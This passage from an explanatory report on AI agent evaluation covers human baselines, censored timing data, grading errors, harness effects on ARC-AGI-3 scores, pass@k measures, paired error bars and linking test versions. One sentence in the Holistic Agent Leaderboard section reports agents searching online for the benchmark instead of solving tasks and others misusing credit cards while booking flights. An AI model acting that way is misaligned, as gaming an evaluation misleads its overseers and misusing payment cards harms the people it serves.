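Baselines cost more for longer tasks, and challenging agents now requires long tasks. At HCAST's hourly rates, the 2,529 hours in METR's original study would cost between $126,000 and $253,000 before bonuses. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that getting two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. That works out to a little over $300 an hour. If the designer needs two successful attempts per task and only half of attempts succeed, the hours could double.

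In the AXRP interview, Rein was unsure whether METR could keep estimating time horizons once tasks take people weeks or months, because the baselines would become so expensive. At an assumed $300 an hour, having three people attempt one 100-hour task would cost $90,000. Finding people may also be hard, since those who can do such work usually have jobs and may not have several weeks free.

One cheaper approach is to estimate the effort behind work people have already done. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR did this for a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. METR calls the figure very uncertain.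 The contributors recalled spending most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and people may not remember such time accurately.

A designer can also pay for baselines on a random sample of tasks at each length and use them to check expert estimates for the rest. For example, timing people on 10 of 50 long tasks would cost 80% less than timing them on all 50, and could show whether the estimates are generally too high or too low. The sample has to include tasks that are hard to grade, because baselines on easily verified tasks alone give little evidence about how long people would need for open-ended research.

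## Reading scores on tasks that people also fail

Human baselines are easiest to collect on tasks that people can finish. People often fail the hardest tasks too, and the test designer has to decide how to treat those tasks and the failed attempts. Some common choices lead to overestimates of agents' capabilities, and others to underestimates.

### Dropping the tasks that people failed

In this invented example, one skilled person attempts each of 20 hard tasks and solves 8. The designer keeps those 8 and drops the other 12, because nobody has shown that they can be solved. An agent also gets one attempt at each task:

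| Invented results | Tasks | People solved | Agent solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 8 | 8 (100%) | 6 (75%) |
| Dropped | 12 | 0 (0%) | 2 (17%) |
| All | 20 | 8 (40%) | 8 (40%) |

The published score is 75%, but the agent solved only 40% of the hard tasks the designer started with. Tasks that are hard for people tend to be hard for agents too, so dropping them removes most of the agent's failures.

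Keeping only the tasks that people solved also makes the agent look worse compared with people. The agent scores 75% on the kept tasks and people score 100%, although both solved the same number of the original 20 tasks. The human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2's leaderboard comes from the same kind of selection.

Designers have good reason to be suspicious of a task that everyone fails, since it may be impossible. METR therefore had someone complete each task at least once. Kwa and colleagues explain that many of these people were METR staff or worked under different conditions, so their attempts don't count in the human baseline. A designer who does this can keep a task that all the paid participants failed, knowing it has a solution.

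Another option is to have experts review the failed tasks and drop only the faulty ones. If reviewers found that 4 of the 12 dropped tasks in the example were impossible, and the agent had passed none of those 4, its score on the remaining 16 would be 50%.

### Attempts that run out of time

The same problem arises within a single task when some people finish it and others don't. In another invented example, ten experts try a task with an eight-hour limit. Four succeed, in 2, 3, 4 and 5 hours, and the other six are still working when the time runs out. The geometric mean of the four successful times is 3.3 hours. But since more than half of the experts were unfinished at eight hours, a typical expert must need longer than that.

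Statisticians handle such data by counting each failure as unfinished work, which shows that the task takes that person longer than eight hours. The simplest version is an exponential model, which assumes that an expert has the same chance of finishing in every hour of work:

total time worked = 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + (6 × 8) = 62 hours

finishing rate = 4 / 62 = 0.065 per hour

median time = ln 2 / 0.065 ≈ 10.7 hours

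The exponential assumption is crude. A lognormal model, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, gives about 9.6 hours for the same data. Both estimates are about three times the success-only figure.

A task's length affects the agent's time horizon. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks like this one, its 50% time horizon is 3.3 hours by the first method, which uses only successful times, and 10.7 hours by the second. The first method therefore understates both how hard the task is and what the agent can do.

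The correction depends on when and why people stopped. If the six unsuccessful experts had all quit after one hour, the total would be 20 hours and the exponential median only 3.5 hours. That would be reasonable if they had quit for unrelated reasons, such as another appointment. If they quit because they saw they were making no progress, the task is harder than a 3.5-hour median suggests, and no formula can calculate how much harder from the times alone.

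### METR's rule for failed attempts

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for using only successful attempts to set a task's length. First, collecting enough attempts to estimate how people's chance of success on each task rises with time would be expensive. Second, many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or a pay scheme that rewarded moving on quickly.

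METR acknowledges that the resulting bias is largest on long tasks, where people often succeeded less than half the time, so its estimates of how fast models are improving may also be too low.

Kwa and colleagues also measured people in the same way as models. People's 50% time horizon was about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Taken literally, this would put OpenAI's o3, which has a horizon of 110 minutes in the same paper, ahead of skilled professionals. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because of the way people failed, and warn against comparing it directly with the models' horizons.

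ErnestScribbler estimated the size of the bias by reanalysing METR's data. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, enough to turn a ten-hour horizon into one of 13 to 15 hours. This is much less than the threefold difference in the invented example, where most people failed.

### Estimated times for the longest tasks

If nobody succeeds at a task, or nobody tries it, METR's researchers estimate how long it would take a person, sometimes with an expert's help or from the time someone took while testing the task. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 6 of 14 in the previous version of the test. Almost all the lengths it added for these long tasks were estimates.

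In March 2026 METR published a sensitivity analysis that measured how unreliable task lengths are. For tasks with several successful attempts, it compared people's times with one another. For tasks with both an earlier estimate and successful times, it compared the two:

| Source of the length | Range that contains 80% of cases |
|---|---|
| One person's successful attempt | Within about 3 times the true length |
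| A researcher's estimate | Within about 4 times the true length |

A task estimated at eight hours could therefore easily take two hours or 32. The true error may be larger on the hardest tasks, because METR could check an estimate only if somebody had completed the task. It also had to treat the average time of the successful attempts as the true length, which leaves out the failed attempts.

These errors tend to inflate the longest estimates rather than cancel out. Suppose 100 tasks all take eight hours, but the estimates range from two hours to 32. Every estimate above 20 hours is then too high. An agent that can do eight-hour work will pass many of the tasks with those estimates and appear able to do work that takes days. METR expects that the lengths of most of its longest tasks are overestimated for this reason, which would make the best models' 50% time horizons too long.

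METR tried two corrections. The first lowered every task length above eight hours to eight, which reduced recent models' 50% time horizons by 10% to 15%. The second added artificial errors to the task lengths, recorded how much the horizons rose, and extended that trend backwards to estimate the horizons with no errors. For Claude Opus 4.6, this reduced the horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

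The second correction is very uncertain because it extends a trend beyond the data. For leading models, METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. It found little effect on the 50% horizons of models older than Claude Opus 4.5, which were further from the end of the scale. METR thinks the 80% horizon should instead be longer, perhaps by about 20%, because it is more sensitive to hard tasks whose assigned lengths are too short.

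METR's analysis didn't account for people who failed to complete tasks. Combining its 36% reduction with ErnestScribbler's increase of 28% to 47% puts Opus 4.6's horizon only 6% to 18% below the original estimate. The calculation is rough, since the two corrections come from separate analyses and may not be independent. But it shows that the two biases are similar in size and run in opposite directions, so correcting only one could make the estimate worse.

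Estimates will probably matter more in future, given the much longer tasks that Newsroom America reports in METR's November 2026 update.

### Grading errors on hard tasks

A grader that makes mistakes at the same rate on every task still distorts hard tasks differently from easy ones. Suppose a grader fails 10% of correct work and passes 10% of incorrect work. An agent that really solves 90% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones would get these scores:

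easy tasks: (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 82%

hard tasks: (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 18%

Most of the agent's work on easy tasks is correct, so the grader errs mainly by rejecting good answers. On hard tasks, where most of the work is wrong, it errs mainly by accepting bad answers, and half of the agent's passes are for wrong answers. People's scores contain the same error if the same grader marks their work, so a human success on a very hard task is also worth rechecking.

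Real graders sometimes pass incorrect work and sometimes fail correct work. Dong and colleagues found that stricter tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of the repairs by 30 leading agents that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. They also cite an audit of OSWorld in which about one in six failed runs should have passed.

The error rate itself may be higher on hard tasks, because fewer people can write the answer key and fewer still can check it. Dong and colleagues cite two 2026 analyses for the claim that reliable keys become unaffordable or impossible once models surpass the people who write them. FrontierMath doesn't clearly show a higher error rate on harder problems. Epoch AI repaired or removed 19 of the 50 problems in its hardest tier (38%), compared with 42% across all tiers. Either the hardest problems had no more errors than the others, or reviewers were less able to find them.

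Human attempts can help find grading errors. If two skilled people independently submit the same answer and the grader rejects both, the designer should check the answer key before recording two failures. The designer should also check any task that an agent passed and every person failed, because the agent may have found a shortcut or benefited from a lax grader instead of solving the task.

### Human references that are easy to beat

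The phrase "above human" can describe very different achievements. Dong and colleagues report that 47.8% of runs on ALE-Bench's programming contests beat the median contestant. On SWE-fficiency, which asks agents to speed up real software, 36.3% of runs beat the expert's improvement. On MLE-bench's machine-learning competitions, 10.8% beat the gold-medal standard. A developer could call all three results superhuman, although beating the median contestant is much less impressive than beating the gold-medal standard.

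A weak human reference makes it easy to claim that an agent is better than people. It also hides how much better some agents are if the score stops rising at the reference. For example, ALE-Bench's ten best agents tied with one another when scored against the median human. Giving partial credit to runs below the median didn't separate them. They separated when runs below the median were still scored pass/fail and credit was added only for the margin above it, so the missing information was entirely about performance above the median.

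METR counts each RE-Bench task as eight hours long, the time limit, although an agent passes by matching an average human score. In METR's March analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 passed four of the five RE-Bench tasks in 86% to 100% of its runs. When METR removed all the publicly available tasks from its test, the model's 50% time horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the RE-Bench tasks were removed.

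These passes may well reflect real ability, because Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on the tasks, and the model was good at similar optimisation work elsewhere. But the passes show that the model can reach an average result on a kind of task it is good at, which is weaker evidence than success on work that takes most people eight hours to get right.

### More attempts for one side

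An agent can also look better than people because it gets more chances. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task and makes eight independent attempts, it has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. If the designer counted only its best attempt, the agent would look far better than a person who solves half of such tasks on the first try. METR now runs each agent six times per task, according to its time-horizon page, and avoids this problem by averaging the runs, so its success rates describe a single attempt.

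*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents for a simulated business client, shows how selection can affect both human and agent scores. Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours and the same grading as the agent. Each person's result was compared with the average of three successful builds by an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. If any builds were unsuccessful, leaving them out would raise the agent's average. The agent still trailed the stronger of the two people on most tasks, but that comparison uses the better of two human attempts. On three tasks the agent did no better than either person.

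Contest winners are an even more selective reference. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) lists results from one ALE-Bench contest, in which the program must draw a shape around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible:

| Contestant | Rounds of self-revision | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 543,052 | $1.80 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16 | 549,790 | $47.50 |
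| Human winner | Not applicable | 566,997 | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra Max | 16 | 589,508 | $59.60 |

Fifteen extra rounds raised Opus 5's score by only 1.2% and cost 26 times as much, so the number of rounds doesn't explain much of the gap between the two models. The list has no one-round score for Astra, so we can't tell whether it would have beaten the winner without the revisions. The winner was the best of all the people who entered, so a fair comparison with a typical contestant would need that contestant's score. A comparison with the best human work should state how many revisions each side made.

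### Reporting results by difficulty

A report that separates results by difficulty lets readers see most of these problems for themselves. This invented report covers 60 tasks, including the 20 hard ones from the first example. One person and one agent each made a single attempt at every task:

| Time a skilled person needs | Tasks | People solved | Agent solved | Agent on tasks people solved | Agent on tasks people failed |
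|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 20 | 19 | 19 | 19 of 19 | 0 of 1 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 20 | 15 | 14 | 13 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| Over 4 hours | 20 | 8 | 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 12 |

The agent scored 68% on all 60 tasks, compared with 70% for people. If the designer had dropped every task that people failed, the agent would have scored 90%. Nearly all of that increase comes from tasks longer than an hour. Each row of the table needs a confidence interval, because 20 tasks give little precision. For 8 successes out of 20, the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 61%.

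OpenAI also reports its agents' success on research tasks by task length. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Separate rates are more informative than one average, which could rise just because researchers gave the agents shorter tasks. But the hours are estimates, and without human success rates for the same tasks, a reader can't tell how often a person would finish them in that time.

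Difficulty levels based on how long tasks take people may not match how difficult the tasks are for agents. In a reanalysis of 228 METR tasks, Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily with length. If a designer splits that range into several levels, agents' scores may not fall from one level to the next.

The designer should also report how many task lengths at each level are measured and how many are estimated. In the invented test, the 42 tasks that people solved have measured times and the other 18 have estimates, 12 of them at the hardest level. The designer should give the agent's results for the two groups both separately and together. A headline score based only on the measured group wouldn't be safer, because it would leave out every task that people failed.

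## Comparing agents under equal conditions

Even with sound tasks, graders and human baselines, "which agent is better?" is too vague to test. One person may want a model to build on, another may want a finished product, and a third may want to know how dangerous a model could be if skilled people used it. Each needs a different comparison, and the same agent may not win all of them.

### Three questions and their conditions

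In a model comparison, evaluators run every model in a common harness to find out which model is better. In a product comparison, they test each complete system as a customer would receive it. An upper estimate shows how much a model can do with the best support available. The three call for different conditions:

| Condition | Model comparison | Product comparison | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
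| Tools | The same simple set for every model | Whatever comes with each product | Anything the task's rules allow |
| Tokens | The same limit, high enough that few runs reach it | Each product's default | More until the score stops rising |
| Time | The same limit, excluding delays from busy servers | The deadline a customer would set | Generous |
| Money | Recorded for every run | The same spending limit, or cost shown beside each score | Large, and disclosed |
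| Attempts | The same number, averaged | One, unless the product retries by itself | Several, with the number disclosed and no use of the answer key to choose among them |
| Tuning | None, or equal effort on practice tasks | Default settings | Expert work on practice tasks that aren't in the test |

A spending limit works better for comparing products than for comparing models because developers can change their prices. OpenAI charged 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A price cut like that gives a model more tokens under a fixed spending limit, even if the model hasn't changed.

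Small differences in tuning matter when scores are close. For the coding test FrontierCode, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra message that asked for clean code and discouraged unnecessary test files. OpenAI says it didn't optimise the wording for the test and that the message resembles one in its Codex product. Including the message would be fair when comparing products, but every model should get the same message when comparing models, especially since Astra's 53.3% on the main set was within 0.2 points of two Claude models' scores.

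Readers often can't tell what conditions agents were tested under. In the audit by Angulo and colleagues, only 13% of documents reported the budget that evaluators used to draw out a model's ability.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

On ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, the same model can score very differently depending on the harness. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

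The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model has to write information in visible notes to keep it. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary.

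OpenAI had already measured the effect of these two features on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. With both features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about one-sixth as many output tokens.

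ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
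| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The two headline scores are the best in each column, and they come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at max to about 80 at low. Each score comes from a single run, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores could be chance, but the gap between the harnesses is too large and consistent to be chance.

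Reasoning effort made a big difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the other, probably because extra thinking on each move partly makes up for losing the earlier thinking. This doesn't explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.

### How ARC Prize and OpenAI read the scores

ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare companies' models, and expects a future artificial general intelligence to solve the games under the Standard conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter score to show how well a model works with its developer's own features. It now publishes both scores and labels each one.

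OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings its customers use, since ChatGPT and Codex both retain reasoning and compact long conversations. Its launch announcement claims that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" and lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that Astra ran in its own harness. The other two scores came from the Standard harness, so the row mixes a product result with two model results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison with Sol spread widely and admits that TNW's own launch coverage repeated it without mentioning the harnesses.

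In the Standard harness, Astra's lead over Opus 5 is about 25 points instead of 70. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window allowed only one run of that model on ARC-AGI-3, at high effort. Astra scored 54.8% at its own "high" setting. The comparison is still approximate, because "high" may mean different amounts of reasoning at different companies.

TNW's title goes too far in the other direction. Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction when it scored 38.3%. That score was on the public games, but the gap between it and 99.9% still suggests that the newer model contributed a great deal. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra.

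The comparison with people also depends on the harness. On 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, but it did so in the Provider Adapter harness. There is a good argument for using that harness here, because human players could remember their plans between moves, and a harness that erases a model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage the people didn't have.

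A common harness can also favour some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that removes it may lower their scores more than those of models trained differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, responded that developers may use general settings available to all their customers, but not harnesses built for the test. He acknowledged that different settings create a "potential parity issue" but considers this acceptable if developers report the settings and the cost.

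Chollet's rule is sensible for comparing products, but it doesn't settle how the models compare. Evaluators could run all the models in two or three common harnesses, including one that retains reasoning for every model that supports it, and check whether the ranking changes.

Later results show why the choice matters. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these scores from December:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
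|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first when models are compared by their best scores, but Fable 5.2 leads in the common Standard harness. Astra and Argon are 20.5 points apart in the Standard harness and 2.5 points apart in the Provider Adapter harness. OpenAI's claim of saturation is therefore right for the Provider Adapter harness but wrong for the Standard one, which still clearly separates the leading models.

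### Harnesses built for a test

To get an upper estimate of what a model can do, evaluators can give it much more help. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize regards these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human players had no such tools.

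People who build a harness can also put their own knowledge of the test into it. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. An upper estimate therefore needs final tasks that the harness's builders have never seen.

This makes some impressive results hard to interpret. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 reached that score in the company's open-source harness, compared with 30.2% in ARC Prize's test. The company describes the harness as minimal and already used in developers' products, so it may not contain anything specific to the games. But the run probably used the public games, since outsiders don't get the semi-private ones. A run on unseen games would show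 how much of the improvement carries over.

A new harness may also give an agent new ways to cheat, so Shao and colleagues advise repeating validity checks whenever the harness changes.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

ARC Prize compares harnesses on one test. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers several tests with shared software. This avoids bugs that appear when each team writes its own version, and the software reduces evaluation time from weeks to hours by running evaluations in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines.

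Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They varied the harness as well as the model, so readers can examine the effect of each separately. The study took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000, or less than $2 per run.

More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs, so evaluators can't assume that a model's highest setting gives its best result. Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score also came from a setting below the maximum. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help inspect the run records and found two problems that accuracy scores alone would not have shown. Some agents searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and others misused credit cards while booking flights.

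### Showing cost beside accuracy

A simple way to compare agents on accuracy and cost is to remove every agent that another dominates. One agent dominates another if it is at least as accurate, costs no more, and is better on at least one of the two measures. The remaining agents form the cost-accuracy frontier, and a buyer can choose among them according to budget.

Of Astra's 12 ARC-AGI-3 runs, only two are on the frontier of cost and score, both in the Provider Adapter harness. The run at max effort scored 98.6% for $17,332, and the run at high effort scored 99.9% for $18,817. Every run in the Standard harness cost more and scored lower than either. The cheapest Standard run was at max effort, possibly because a model that thinks more about each move needs fewer moves. The price per token would have misled a buyer about which setting was cheapest.

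ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted and $5 more per game completed. At those rates, the 99.9% run cost as much as about 1,060 completed human games. All 12 runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. That limit also applies to outside researchers who submit systems for verification, so they had much less to spend than ARC Prize spent on Astra.

Developers' own cost comparisons need the same care. OpenAI claimed in November that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI compared Astra at the xhigh setting with Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting. Astra's score also covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

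The missing tasks probably don't explain the lead. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which scored 59.3% in OpenAI's September table. If both figures use the same scoring, Fable 5.2 scored about 59%, and full marks on the nine missing tasks would have raised that by only three points. The settings matter more to the cost claim, because Fable 5.2 might have scored almost as well for much less money at a lower setting. The comparison therefore needs several settings for each model.

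Time can matter as much as money. On the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

When one agent solves more tasks but costs more, the cost of each additional success helps compare them. Suppose one agent solves 60 of 100 tasks at $2 per task, and another solves 66 at $6 per task. The first costs $3.33 per solved task and the second $9.09, but the second agent's six extra successes cost $400, or about $67 each. That would be cheap for finding a serious security flaw but expensive for filling in a form.

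### One success in k attempts, or k successes

For the $600 that the second agent costs, the cheaper agent could attempt every task three times. Whether this helps depends on whether the user can recognise a correct result. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time = p^k

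If an agent has a 70% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 97.3% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 34.3% chance of succeeding all three times. Researchers often call these measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts.

Jarmak recommends choosing a measure that defines failure much as it would be defined in actual use. For mathematical proofs that a program can check, the right measure is how often the agent succeeds at least once, since the user can discard the failures. This measure also suits tests of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. A company whose agent handles customers' refunds needs to know how often the agent gets every case right.

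Real attempts are rarely independent in the way these formulas assume. For example, an agent might always solve 70% of the tasks and never solve the rest. Its average would still be 70%, and both of the other measures would also be 70%, however many attempts it made.

SRE-Bench, in which models figure out how a program works without seeing its source code, shows this effect. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If each attempt had an independent 55.9% chance of success, Sol would have solved about 96% within four. Sol evidently kept failing most of the tasks it failed once. GPT-6 Astra rose from 88.0% to 99.2%, so there were few tasks it could never solve.

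A score that counts only questions answered correctly on every attempt will look low beside single-attempt scores. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test using spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its single-attempt accuracy could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always fails the remaining questions, to about 91%, if every question is equally hard and the attempts are independent.

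To estimate either measure, evaluators should run each task more than k times. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and succeeds on c of them, they can calculate how often a random choice of k attempts would include at least one success, or only successes:

at least one = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

all = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For seven successes in ten attempts and k = 3, the estimates are 99.2% and 29.2%. Evaluators then average the results over all tasks. Putting the observed 70% into the simpler formulas would give biased estimates, because the true success rate may be higher or lower than 70%.

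### Error bars and paired comparisons

The two invented agents solved 60 and 66 of 100 tasks, but another set of tasks might have given a different result. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score, so it runs from about 50% to 70% for the first agent and from about 57% to 75% for the second. This overlap alone doesn't show that the agents are equally good. Assuming the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the second agent's six-point lead is about −7 to 19 points.

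A task-by-task comparison gives a narrower interval:

| Invented results | Second agent solved | Second agent failed |
|---|---|---|
| First agent solved | 52 | 8 |
| First agent failed | 14 | 26 |

On 78 tasks, the agents got the same result. All the evidence about which is better comes from the other 22, where the second agent won 14 and the first won eight. If b = 14, c = 8 and n = 100:

lead = (b − c) / n = 6 points

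standard error = √[ b + c − (b − c)² / n ] / n = 4.65 points

95% interval = 6 ± 1.96 × 4.65, or about −3 to 15 points

The paired interval is about a third narrower, but it still includes zero. If the agents were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would happen about 29% of the time. The data therefore don't support ranking the second agent above the first on a leaderboard.

The same calculation shows how large a test would need to be. If the agents continued to win 14% and 8% of the tasks:

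n = 1.96² × (0.22 − 0.06²) / 0.06² ≈ 231 tasks

With 231 tasks, the confidence interval for an observed six-point lead would just exclude zero. But results vary from test to test, so even if the true lead were six points, a test of this size would have only about an even chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would require roughly 475 tasks.

If evaluators run each agent several times, they should calculate its success rate on each task, subtract one agent's rate from the other's, and base the confidence interval on how much these differences vary between tasks. Treating 100 tasks with five runs each as 500 separate tasks would make the interval too narrow. Evaluators should also treat variants of the same template as a group. Extra runs reduce the noise from each agent's inconsistency, but evaluators need more tasks to learn whether one agent's lead holds beyond the 100 in the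 test.

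## Putting old and new versions of a test on one scale

Agents that attempt the same tasks are easy to compare, but agents released a year apart have often taken different versions of a test. The older agent's model may no longer be available to run on the new version. To compare the two agents, analysts have to estimate how much harder or easier the new version is.

### Linking two versions with anchor tasks

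Anchor tasks are tasks that the designer keeps in both versions of a test to link their scores. In an invented example, one agent scores 70% on the old test and another scores 55% on the new one. On the 30 anchor tasks, the first agent scores 60% and the second scores 80%. The second agent therefore looks better despite its lower overall score, and the new test looks harder.

To estimate by how much, analysts can use item response theory, a statistical method that testing organisations developed for exams. It treats each attempt as a contest between an agent's ability and a task's difficulty:

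P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P(success) is the agent's chance of solving the task, θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a is the task's discrimination (how sharply the chance of success rises with ability), and exp is the exponential function. Ability and difficulty are measured in units called logits. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If a is 1, an agent one logit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and an agent two logits above it has an 88% chance.

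If the anchors are all equally difficult and a is 1, the natural logarithm of each agent's odds of success gives its position relative to the anchors:

first agent: ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41

second agent: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

lead: 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98 logits

A lead of 0.98 logits means that the second agent's odds of solving any given task are about 2.7 times the first agent's. The lead has a large margin of error, because it depends on only 30 tasks:

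standard error = √[ 1 / (30 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 1 / (30 × 0.8 × 0.2) ] = 0.59

95% margin = 1.96 × 0.59 = 1.15 logits

The true lead could therefore be from about −0.2 to 2.1 logits, so the two agents might be equally good. With 120 anchors and the same percentages, the margin would halve to 0.58, and the interval would be about 0.4 to 1.6 logits.

The link also lets analysts estimate how an agent would score on a version it never took. If the tasks within each version are equally difficult too, the second agent would score about 86% on the old test, and the first would score about 31% on the new one. The new test is about 1.6 logits harder. But error in the anchor scores alone could put the second agent's score on the old test anywhere from 66% to 95%.

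Real anchors vary in difficulty, and ignoring this makes the lead look too small. Suppose half the anchors were two logits easier than the middle of the scale and half two logits harder. The same scores of 60% and 80% would then put the second agent about 1.5 logits ahead. Analysts need results from many agents to estimate each task's difficulty separately.

The anchors should also cover the same skills as the rest of the test. If they are mostly short repairs and the new agent has improved mainly at short repairs, the link will exaggerate the agent's general progress. The harness and budget also have to match across versions, or a better harness will be mistaken for a better model.

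### Leaked anchors and accumulated error

Anchors stay in use longer than other tasks, so their answers have more time to leak. Suppose the second agent in the example is no better than the first and would have solved 18 of the 30 anchors without having seen any answers. It has seen the answers to six others, so it solves 24, and the analyst concludes that it is 0.98 logits ahead.

This mistake also affects comparisons with later agents. The second agent still scored 55% on the new test, so the analyst also overestimates that test's difficulty by 0.98 logits. The analyst then overestimates the ability of every later agent that takes the new test by the same amount relative to older agents, even if the later agent has never seen an anchor.

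When a few anchors leak, they become easier relative to the others. The analyst can find them by estimating the anchors' difficulty separately for old and new agents, and can drop any whose difficulty has changed much more than the rest. This check fails if all the anchors leak together, because none stands out.

A better check is to run an old model on the new tasks, if it is still available. In the example, the link predicts that the first agent would score 31% on the new test. If it scored about 55% instead, like the second agent, the analyst would know that the anchors had produced a wrong link.

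Errors also build up when a test has many versions. In the invented rotation schedule, which replaces a quarter of the tasks every three months, the first and fifth quarters have no tasks in common, so an analyst has to compare them through the versions in between. If each of the four links has a 95% margin of 0.58 logits and the errors are independent, the margin for the whole chain is 0.58 × √4, or about 1.15 logits. A single link with 30 anchors would be as precise as this chain, which uses 120 anchors at every link.

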